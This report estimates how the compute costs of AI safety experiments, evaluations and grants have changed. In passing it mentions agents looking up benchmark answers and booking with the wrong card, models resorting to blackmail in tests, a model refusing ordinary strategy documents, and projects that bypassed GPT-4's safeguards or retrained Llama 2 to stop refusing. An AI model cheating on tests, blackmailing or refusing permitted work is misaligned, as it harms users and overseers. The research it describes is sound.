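Researchers can save more by switching to a smaller model with the same abilities, but it is hard to tell when two models are equally capable. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs takes about a fifth of the compute per token. That model scored 92.8% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, close to R1's 97.3%, but 49.1% on the science benchmark GPQA, compared with 71.5% for R1. The smaller model could be a good substitute in an experiment on mathematical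 reasoning but a poor one in an experiment on scientific knowledge.

### Growth factors for the three cost measures

The table converts these series into yearly growth factors for the cost of an experiment. A factor below 1 means the experiment gets cheaper.

| Experiment | Calculation | Growth factor of cost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-task, querying the cheapest model that reaches a given score | 1 / 13 | 0.08 | 0.05–0.14 |
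| Fixed-task, paying market-wide list prices for the same number of tokens | 1 − 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41–0.90 |
| Fixed-task, training with the same number of FLOP | 1 / 1.49 | 0.67 | 0.60–0.74 |
| Current-model, processing the same number of tokens on rented or owned chips | √5 / 1.49 | 1.5 | 1.2–1.8 |
| Current-model, asking the same test questions through an API | Measured directly in dollars | – | 3–18 |
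| Proportional | 5 / 1.49 | 3.4 | 2.4–4.4 |

The ranges mean different things in different rows. The first row's range comes from the differences between games and mathematics, and the second row's is Zhu's 95% interval. The rows that divide by 1.49 combine the ends of Epoch AI's 90% ranges. Where both compute and price-performance are uncertain, the combined range is wider than a 90% range.

Dividing the first two rows by the price-performance factor of 1.49 would count cheaper chips twice, because prices for using models already reflect them, along with smaller models and changes in companies' profits. If the 13-fold fall includes the full improvement in chips, the other causes account for a factor of about 8.7.

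The fourth row relies on the rule of thumb that a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, so fivefold growth in training compute means about 2.2 times as much compute per token. The rule may overstate the increase for models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

The fifth row shows a much steeper rise. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models had become larger and reasoned more before answering. A safety team could keep its costs closer to those in the fourth row by limiting the length of answers, but it would then be testing the model with less reasoning than users might get.

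All the rows that divide by 1.49 assume that researchers benefit from better chips at the rate Epoch AI measured. A team that rented the same type of GPU as before in early 2026 got no such improvement and paid 30% more. If rental prices stayed at that level for the rest of the year, the team's costs in 2026 would grow by a factor of 1.3 for a fixed training job, 2.9 for processing the same number of tokens with the newest model, and 6.5 for a proportional experiment.

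## What individual safety experiments have cost

Published safety experiments range from a fine-tuning run that used less than $50 of GPU time to a set of training runs under a $476,000 contract. Few safety papers report their compute, and fewer give a price. Those that do usually count only the runs behind the published results and omit failed ones, so most of the figures below are minimums for their projects. AI companies often use their own chips and so have no rental bill to report. The sample also favours cheap work, because teams can't run experiments they can't afford.

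### Fine-tuning with human feedback

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, continued text well but often failed to follow users' instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether people's judgments could correct this. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

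The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but it was no less biased.

The paper gives compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

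| Training run (175 billion parameters) | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Share of GPT-3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's pre-training | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Imitating the contractors' examples | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that making a model better aligned costs little compared with pre-training it. They also thought that, for OpenAI's customers, it was a better investment than a larger model. The figures in the table exclude the contractors' pay and the team's trial runs. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the total including these was still "a fraction" of what GPT-3 had cost, but they didn't give the fraction.

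Researchers could soon run similar training on a single machine. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback, reports that imitating 10,000 example answers took less than an hour on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Reinforcement learning reached its best results in less than two hours on the same machine, which would cost at most $48 at $3 per GPU-hour. Another method avoids the upfront cost of this training by having the model write 16 answers and using the reward model to pick the best. Each answer then costs about 16 times as much, so the method suits short experiments better than long ones.

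The difference in cost between these two papers doesn't show how fast prices fell, because OpenAI was training a very large model for its customers, while *AlpacaFarm* compared training methods on a model small enough for one machine.

### Interpretability

At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, and it is hard to tell what they mean. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild such a list from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will correspond to a concept people can recognise.

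Training autoencoders for a whole model was too expensive for most researchers outside companies, so Google DeepMind released a set for anyone to use. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. The set covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

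Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders trained on recordings of three Gemma 2 models' activity, took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. Google DeepMind (2024) also put it at about 15% of the compute for training Gemma 2 9B, excluding one part of that model's training. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, running 16 billion tokens through all three models to record their activity takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 2% of the total. Most of the rest presumably went into training the autoencoders, many of which learned from the same recordings. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of recordings to disk because storing them for weeks was usually at least ten times cheaper than producing them again.

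Other researchers can now use these autoencoders without paying to train them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used 26 of them, one for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. All its experiments took 250 GPU-hours on a machine with four A40 GPUs, or less than three days if all four ran continuously. About 240 of those hours went into turning groups of dictionary entries up or down to see how they affected the model. The total excludes training the autoencoders, so it would understate the cost of the same study on a model for which nobody had released any.

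In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a larger set, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes autoencoders that span several layers, to trace a computation through the model. In a simple design, the compute for these grows with the square of the number of layers. The team used more efficient code so that compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and shortened training by starting from the finished single-layer autoencoders.

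Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the first set.

### Training models from scratch

Retraining an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had not been trained on text about dangerous biology. They used a list of 6,178 terms to find suspect documents. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pre-training data. Other versions used a small classifier to recheck some or all of the suspect documents.

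The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with the filter and some without. On a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons, where guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model scored 53% and the strictly filtered one 40%. The two models had about the same general abilities. The filtered models also withstood training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. They could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

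Each training run took 3.14 × 10²² FLOP and about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 H100s. The standard formula, which assumes 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, gives 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. The team used 8.32 instead of 6, mainly because its software repeated some calculations to save memory.

At $2 per GPU-hour, one run would cost about $31,000. The contract for all the project's pre-training was worth $476,000, enough for about 15 such runs at that price, about 10 at $3, or about 20 at $1.50. The team may have paid a different rate or left some of the time unused. Even so, estimating the project's compute bill from the cost of one finished model could easily give a figure ten times too low.

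FLOP can also be a poor guide to cost. The most thorough filtering took less than 1% as many FLOP as training a model, but it ran for a day and a half on 80 H100s. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% as many as a training run. Much of the filtering was a keyword search, which runs on CPUs, so the team may have been paying for idle GPUs.

Training one of these models took about 1/20,000 of Grok 4's training compute, by the standard formula. A run using 1/10,000, or 5 × 10²² FLOP, would take about 34,500 GPU-hours at the same efficiency and cost $69,000 at $2 an hour. That is less than the $112,000 calculated earlier for a proportional experiment of that size, because O'Brien and colleagues used their chips more efficiently than that estimate assumed.

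Five months later, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) also trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, to test whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about badly behaved AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and some of the effect survived later training. To keep pace with the frontier's long-term growth rate, an experiment would have needed about twice as much compute as five months before, but these models had no more parameters than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

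### AI agents that run experiments

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere began to report the cost of experiments that AI agents had designed and run. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may face this problem if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion to judge which of two chat replies was better.

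The score measures how much of the possible improvement the strong model achieves:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that 800 hours of combined work by AI agents cost about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour. In the experiment, a student model scores 0 if it is no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, while two of the researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days adjusting earlier methods.

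The agents' best method also worked on other data, scoring 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for coding, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They had tried only one way of drawing out the model's knowledge, and suspected that it hadn't worked well enough. If the method doesn't work on larger models, the $18,000 paid for a result that applies only to small ones.

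*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to retrain a small open-weight model. Each proposal got about half an hour on one H200 GPU. The agents produced 1,601 methods across all the runs. At half an hour each, training would have taken about 800 GPU-hours, a twentieth of the time for one *Deep Ignorance* model.

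The best methods reduced all ten problems on tests that the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Experienced safety researchers had also proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents found a better one each time, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' best method for a problem came from about 150 attempts.

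Each agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. When agents take over this work, spending shifts from salaries to inference, so compute takes up a larger share of the budget even if the total falls.

The $22 an hour in the first study includes the GPUs used to train the models, while the $4 in the second covers only the agents' own tokens, so the drop does not measure how costs changed over time.

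Chen and colleagues also ran a more ambitious experiment, in which 12 agents worked for a week on all ten problems together in a 32-billion-parameter model and another 12 did the same in a 72-billion-parameter model. At the same $4 rate, API fees would rise to about $8,000 for each team, plus GPU time. The researchers expect some harder problems to appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each test of a fix for those problems would take far longer than half an hour.

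### The cost of testing models and agents

Testing models was already expensive before agents became common. In 2022 Stanford released HELM, a set of tests covering 30 models and 42 types of task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, puts the total cost of running it at roughly $100,000. API fees ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model, while the open-weight models needed 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours each. Researchers later found that they could rank the models in nearly the same order with a hundredth of the compute or less, because many of the questions added little information.

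Agents cost more to test because they take many steps to finish a task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, with tasks ranging from fixing software to handling airline bookings. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. The average attempt cost $1.84 and used about 115,000 tokens.

Higher spending often did not improve results. In 21 of 36 comparisons, telling a model to reason for longer left its accuracy unchanged or lowered it. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, an agent based on GPT-5 cost $171 to run and one based on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by two percentage points. The two agents also used different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Records of the attempts showed problems that the scores did not reflect, such as agents booking flights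 with the wrong credit card or looking up a benchmark's answers online.

Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences were among the funders. OpenAI provided free API credits for testing its models, so grants didn't have to cover the full $40,000. The team skipped one test, Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, because it expected the test to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else together.

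The leaderboard has since grown. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total cost of about $46,000 for 242 agent runs, and a median of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* treats the $46,000 as an independent reproduction of the $40,000, but both totals come from the same leaderboard. Testing agents only on tasks of medium difficulty can cut the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 with little effect on the ranking, a far smaller saving than for HELM.

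Longer and harder tasks raise the cost of each result. The table shows the highest cost the Hugging Face article lists for one evaluation, divided by the number of tasks. The last three rows convert GPU time into dollars at $1.50 an hour for an A10 and $2.50 for an H100.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Highest cost of one evaluation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses scientific data | 102 | $77 | $0.75 |
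| Online Mind2Web | Completes a task on a website | 300 | $1,610 | $5 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces a paper's results from its code | 45 | $510 | $11 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes a fault in a software project | 50 | $1,600 | $32 |
| MLE-Bench | Trains models for a competition, for 24 hours | 75 | $5,500 | $73 |
| RE-Bench | Does AI research engineering, for up to 8 hours | 7 | $840, GPUs only | $120 |
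| PaperBench | Replicates an AI paper from scratch, for 12 hours | 20 | $9,500 | $475 |

An experiment's cost depends on more than the length of the task. An MLE-Bench attempt lasts 24 hours, twice as long as one on PaperBench, but costs less than a sixth as much. Running an agent based on OpenAI's o1 on PaperBench costs about $400 in API fees per paper, and grading adds $66. On MLE-Bench, the API fees are only about $37 per competition, probably because the agent spends much of its time waiting for models to train on a cheap GPU.

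Safety testers often need to know whether an agent behaves well every time, which takes repeated attempts. On τ-bench, a test of customer service, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% for a single attempt to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. A tester who only wants to know which tasks an agent completes every time could save money by dropping each task after its first failure. With a 60% success rate, 40% of the tasks would need only one attempt, and the test would cost at most 5.2 times as much as a single round, instead of 8 times.

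### Similar experiments in different years

Very few of these experiments are similar enough to show how costs have changed. HELM and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard each tested a range of models that were current at the time, and the two Gemma Scope projects each built interpretability tools for what were then Google's newest open-weight models. These two pairs come closest to the current-model measure, although the number of runs differed within each pair.

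| Pair | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM and Holistic Agent Leaderboard, cost per model tested | $3,300 (2022) | $4,400 (2025) | 1.1 |
| The same pair, with the skipped $20,000 test added | $3,300 (2022) | $6,700 (2025) | 1.3 |
| Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, data stored | 22.5 petabytes (July 2024) | 110 petabytes (December 2025) | 3.1 |

The first pair compares different kinds of tests, since HELM mostly required single answers while the later leaderboard used long agent tasks. The cost per model still rose only slightly, and one skipped test changes the growth factor from 1.1 to 1.3.

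The second pair measures storage, which may have grown faster or slower than compute. The largest model had 27 billion parameters both times, so probably much of the increase came from covering more of its layers and adding smaller models. A team that studied the same few layers of each new model would have seen its storage grow more slowly.

None of the experiments provides a good comparison for the fixed-task measure. The closest is a price cut that Kapoor and colleagues mention. By September 2025, OpenAI charged 80% less for o3 than at its release, so repeating an old test of o3 with the same number of tokens would have cost a fifth as much.

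Researchers also adapt their experiments to their budgets. O'Brien and colleagues stopped enlarging their training runs once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the biology test, and used the rest of their compute to test filters. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the $20,000 test with one on a cheaper model. If teams regularly make such choices, their spending can stay level while the experiments they would have preferred become more expensive.

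## Whether compute is what limits independent safety research

Rising compute costs hold back independent research only if researchers need more compute than they can get. A 2026 analysis of 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 offers the most direct evidence on a related question, whether the work needed the most capable models. The analysis was meant to test the claim, often made by leaders of AI companies, that progress in safety depends on progress in AI itself.

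### What published research needed

The author used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score the 521 works from three yearly reviews of the field on a scale of 1 to 4. The model received each work's text and publication date, a list of the AI models used in it, and information about the most capable language model at the time. It gave no score to 44 works for lack of evidence, which left 477.

| Score | What the central result needed | Example | Share of scored works |
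|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No experiments on AI models | A mathematical definition of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted | 12.4% |
| 2 | Only models below the frontier | A training method that protects models against unforeseen attacks, tested on Llama 2 7B and two older models | 52.0% |
| 3 | Weaker models were enough, but stronger ones improved the work | A test of whether AI agents would blackmail people | 32.9% |
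| 4 | A frontier model | A method that trains OpenAI's o1 to reason about safety rules before it answers | 2.7% |

The blackmail study scored 3 rather than 4 even though it tested o3 and Claude Opus 4, which were frontier models at the time. DeepSeek-R1 also resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials, so the researchers could have found the behaviour without the frontier models.

Highly cited work depended more on capable models. Among the quarter of works with the most citations per year, 7.3% scored 4 and 47.9% scored 3. But citations measure attention, and AI companies may attract more of it for reasons unrelated to their models. Their staff contributed to 36% of all the works and 52% of the most cited ones.

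The differences between subfields were larger. In evaluations, 62.5% of works scored 3, because testing what new models can do requires access to them. Control and monitoring, which includes ways to supervise a model that may be working against its users, had the largest share of works scoring 4, at 8.9%. In interpretability, 86.5% of works scored 1 or 2, and all 43 works of theory did too.

The share of works that needed a frontier model fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. The 2025 figure is about five works out of 268, so scoring a few works differently could change the trend. A clearer change came in 2023, when the share of works scoring 1 or 2 fell to 61%, from 88% before 2023, probably because capable chat models had become available to study. That share has stayed close to 61% since.

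The share of 4s stayed low when the author changed the instructions. On a random sample of 100 works, the original instructions and a stricter version produced no 4s, while a more lenient version produced 5%. The line between 2 and 3 is less certain. The author scored ten works by hand and agreed with the model on five. The other five scores differed by one point, and the model's score was higher in four of them.

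These results can't show how much research a lack of compute has prevented, because experiments that nobody could afford didn't produce papers. The share of published work that needed frontier models would also have fallen if researchers outside AI companies had lost access to them after 2023. The dataset also leaves out unpublished work from inside these companies, where frontier models are easiest to use.

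The scale also measures a model's capability, not the compute an experiment uses. *Deep Ignorance* would probably score 2, because its models had only 6.9 billion parameters, yet its pre-training contract was worth $476,000. A study that uses a few hundred prompts on the newest model could score 4 and cost very little. The analysis is good evidence that most safety research doesn't need the best model in existence, but weaker evidence about how many GPUs the research needs.

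### What researchers say about compute

Surveys can identify some of the projects that researchers changed or abandoned. For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the US, mostly in June 2022, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

If their project's budget doubled, 52% of respondents would spend the extra money first on researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would start with compute, and a similar share with data. Specialised knowledge or skill was rated very or extremely important to the success of their most recent significant project by 90% of respondents, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute.

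Compute still affected their work. Over the previous two years, 76% had revised a project at least sometimes because they lacked compute, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason. A shortage of compute seems more likely to shrink a project than stop it. The 521-work analysis can't detect that effect because the smaller project still produces a paper.

The team told AIhub they were surprised by the results because they had expected researchers to put compute above everything else. But the researchers who used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough. CSET, the Georgetown centre where the team worked, warned that providing large amounts of compute could widen inequalities between researchers.

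The survey is a weak guide to safety research in 2026. It predates ChatGPT and covered AI research in general, including robotics and computer vision. Many safety researchers now study large language models, so they resemble the survey's heavy compute users more than its average respondent.

Academics reported tighter limits two years later. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 of them at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days*. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Most (85%) had no money for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's compute at 3 out of 5 or lower. One said the wait for GPUs could reach two to three days, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

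Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how fast such equipment can train models. With the fastest settings they found, four A100s would take 18 days to train the 1-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open research models, and 170 days to train the 6.9-billion-parameter version. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were the same size as the larger Pythia model, and each took five days to train on 128 H100s. A typical academic group could fine-tune or analyse such a model but couldn't realistically train several from scratch to compare them.

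Access to GPUs is also much less equal than averages suggest. Of the 229 language researchers who reported their access in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% could use fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people, each with more than 100, accounted for 86% of the total. A US government pilot programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, has given some groups more access. It supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), but it is now in transition.

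Much less is known about safety researchers in particular. *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?* asked them to fill in a form about their needs, to see whether a shared cluster would be worth building, but the results don't seem to have been published. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which covers research with human participants in AI safety and ethics, one researcher estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. That is plausible for small fine-tuning experiments but far too low for large agent tests or pre-training.

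### Evaluators and access to models

People who test new models describe a different problem, in which a lack of money is hard to separate from a lack of access to the models. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published by Axios in July 2026, reports that evaluators said large tests were becoming too expensive to build and run. Some said they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release.

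Independent testers often had to share one connection to the model, and the AI company limited how many requests it would accept. A larger grant doesn't help a team that has already reached this limit. If the company allows only 1,000 agent runs a day, a test that needs 10,000 can't finish in four days.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the short deadlines, limited access and high costs all arise because evaluators depend on companies to let them in voluntarily and so have to stay on good terms with them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that outsiders should test models during training, since a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before release. This would require companies to give evaluators more access than they do now.

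Some of the costs have nothing to do with compute. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder hacking benchmark based on unpublished software vulnerabilities. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that each vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A benchmark with 20 of them could therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone tested a model.

Other kinds of research need more than the ability to send prompts. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, based partly on interviews with researchers, found that insufficient access to models often limits their work, though the access they need varies widely by subject. Companies usually provide only an API, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators rarely, if ever, see a model's internals or training data. A larger compute budget doesn't give an interpretability team this access, though the team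 could study an open-weight model instead.

*Model access for third parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, warns that outsiders may fall further behind company staff in the models they can use, and argues that preventing this should be one of the outside safety community's top priorities for the following 6 to 12 months. It lists five causes, starting with the one expected to matter most: models that companies never release, delays before release, safeguards that block legitimate work, costs and rate limits, and techniques such as fine-tuning that only insiders can use. The post ranks cost fourth on the grounds that philanthropists could cover it, perhaps with billions of dollars, if companies sold access to their best internal models without a markup.

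To show why delays could matter, the post uses a forecast in which AI speeds up software research 84-fold inside the leading company by February 2029. Outsiders whose models were three months older would get a 9-fold speed-up. The author warns that these figures probably overstate the gap, since much of the outsiders' work isn't software research. The figures also depend on a forecast of extremely fast progress.

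Reports of blocked work are more concrete, but they conflict. One researcher who replied to the post said safeguards against hacking, including those on Claude Opus 4.8, had been a huge problem for work on AI control. Another, at the research group Forethought, said Claude Fable 5 fairly often refused to help with ordinary strategy documents. A third had used it for hours of interpretability work on small models without trouble.

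Access also differs between companies. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual guardrails to test, while Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable without its filters on AI research. An evaluation could therefore be possible on one company's model but not on another's, even at the same price.

### What compute grants buy

Some grants pay specifically for compute, which shows that funders consider it a limit for at least some groups. Two of these grants have supported Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2022, an organisation called Hofvarpnir Studios received $1,443,540 over three years to build and run a cluster for the lab, which researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI could also use (Good Ventures, *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*, 2022). In May 2025, the university received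 $2,587,634 over three years to buy compute for the lab (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*, 2025).

The second grant is 79% larger than the first. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would pay for about 1.3 million GPU-hours, enough to run 49 GPUs for three years. That is more than ten times what a typical academic in the 2024 survey could use, though a whole lab shares it. It would cover about 83 training runs like those in *Deep Ignorance*, or 23 experiments that each used one ten-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. The lab can therefore run serious experiments with mid-sized models, but running an experiment of the latter size every seven weeks or so would use up the entire grant in three years, even if frontier training compute stopped growing.

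The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs a cluster of 256 A100s that researchers can use for free, with staff to help them. In 2025, CAIS accepted new outside applications only from people with a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. At 30% utilisation, the whole cluster would need about 24 days to match one ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

Several of the cluster's best-known projects needed far less compute. In one, researchers found a way to automatically generate text that bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another team spent a few hundred dollars retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests. Free access to suitable GPUs and technical help may have mattered more to such projects than the cluster's size.

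Other groups receive compute as one part of their support. *What research commons can learn from UBI* describes centres that the Foresight Institute is opening in San Francisco and Berlin to provide grants, office space and local compute.

The largest recent grant for research of this kind is also meant for small and medium experiments. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it will buy tokens for partly automated reasoning and GPUs for low- and medium-scale experiments, but won't do large training runs. It wants to combine theory with experiments, using mathematical arguments to help researchers decide which experiments are worth running.

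Resolution still expects to need a lot of compute. Its launch post says that most of its expected impact depends on successfully automating research, "which means lots of tokens". It planned to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, then at least ten times as much if it could show many lines of automated research working in parallel. An organisation with 40 to 80 staff might therefore want to spend more than $1 billion, even without large training runs.

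### Compute's share of budgets

Few organisations publish how much of their budget goes to compute, but MATS, a 12-week fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, advertises each fellow's stipend and compute budget. In summer 2026, each fellow received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget for the whole programme. MATS advertised monthly figures for autumn 2026 and winter 2027.

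| MATS programme | Stipend per month | Compute per month | Compute as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | $5,000 | $4,000 | 44% |
| Autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 | 62% |
| Winter 2027, technical tracks | $6,400 | Up to $16,000 | Up to 71% |

MATS's monthly compute budget doubled from summer to autumn, and the winter maximum is twice the autumn budget. Fellows on non-technical tracks can spend up to $8,000. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues reported for an AI agent, $16,000 would keep five or six agents running all month. MATS may have raised its budgets mainly to pay for such agents, but it doesn't give a reason in its announcements.

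These percentages overstate compute's share of the programme's total costs because they leave out housing, meals, travel and staff. They also compare compute with a trainee's stipend rather than an experienced researcher's pay. At Chen and colleagues' rate of $150 an hour, an experienced researcher costs about $300,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. If that researcher used $16,000 of compute every month, compute would be 39% of the combined cost. At $8,000 a month, it would be 24%.

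At the other end of the range, Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving for a compute budget in July 2026, followed by $22.7 million in general support in October. The compute grant is only 2.6% of the combined amount, but Epoch AI can also spend general support on compute, and much of its work is collecting and analysing data.

Resolution may spend a large share of its budget on compute. If its $160 million grant lasts three years, as assumed earlier, and it employs 80 people throughout, it will have about $670,000 a year for each of them. With 40 people, it will have $1.3 million each. Resolution pays well by nonprofit standards, but these sums leave room for a large compute bill.

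Donated compute makes it harder to estimate how much compute independent safety research uses. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists access to OpenAI's products, worth an estimated $120,000, that OpenAI donated in March 2026. Grant totals leave out gifts like this, as well as free university GPUs and API credits, and a group's cash accounts can show almost no spending on compute even when its research depends on it.

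The effect of compute prices on a research group's total costs depends on how much of its budget goes to compute. If the price of compute doubles, total costs rise by 3% for a group that spends 3% of its budget on compute and by 40% for one that spends 40%.

### Researchers, founders and grantmakers

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that hiring excellent researchers and engineers was the main constraint on publishing more and better research. METR competes for them with AI companies, whose pay has risen steeply, so its recruitment depends partly on how much money it can raise. A shortage of people can therefore also be a shortage of funding, for salaries rather than GPUs.

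Newcomers are plentiful, but experienced researchers who can supervise them are much harder to find. According to a forecast in a spring 2026 review of hiring in the field, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year, even though many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Extra compute may not help a newcomer without a supervisor to advise on which experiments are worth doing.

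New organisations also compete for the same experienced people. Resolution acknowledged that a shortage of researchers for founding teams was already making the field's money harder to spend, and that its own recruitment might worsen the shortage. However, the spring review found only anecdotal evidence that founders were scarce, and researchers who could start organisations may prefer research, which brings more status in the field.

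Julian Hazell, who used to make grants at Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. The number is growing quickly. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. Muehlhauser said that some generalist grantmakers had joined his team straight from university and moved a lot of money within 18 months. But he said the team could take on only a limited number of them before it needed more experienced managers.

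The shortage affects which applicants get money as well as how much the field receives. Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff could spend more time creating new organisations. Researchers who would have applied to it, perhaps for a modest compute budget, now have one fewer place to apply.

One proposal is to pay for results. A funder would announce what it wanted and how much it would pay, and anyone who achieved it could collect the money. Grantmakers would not have to choose recipients in advance, but the approach suits expensive experiments poorly because researchers would have to pay for compute before they knew whether they would win. This favours groups that already have money.

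Grantmakers can spend a large sum more quickly and easily on compute, because they can double the compute budget of a group that already does good work without finding a founder or waiting a year for the group to hire. This makes larger compute budgets attractive when grantmakers are scarce, whether or not compute is the group's greatest need.

### Whether donors should pay for large experiments

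In one online discussion among effective altruists, a safety supporter asked how much compute an experiment could use before it stopped being a good use of donations. The supporter thought a $10 experiment on AI control needed little justification, but one that cost $5,000 or $10,000 was competing with charities that save lives. The supporter worried most that a researcher may start an experiment that costs as much as a year's salary without anyone asking how it would reduce the risks from AI, even though organisations think carefully before they create a job.

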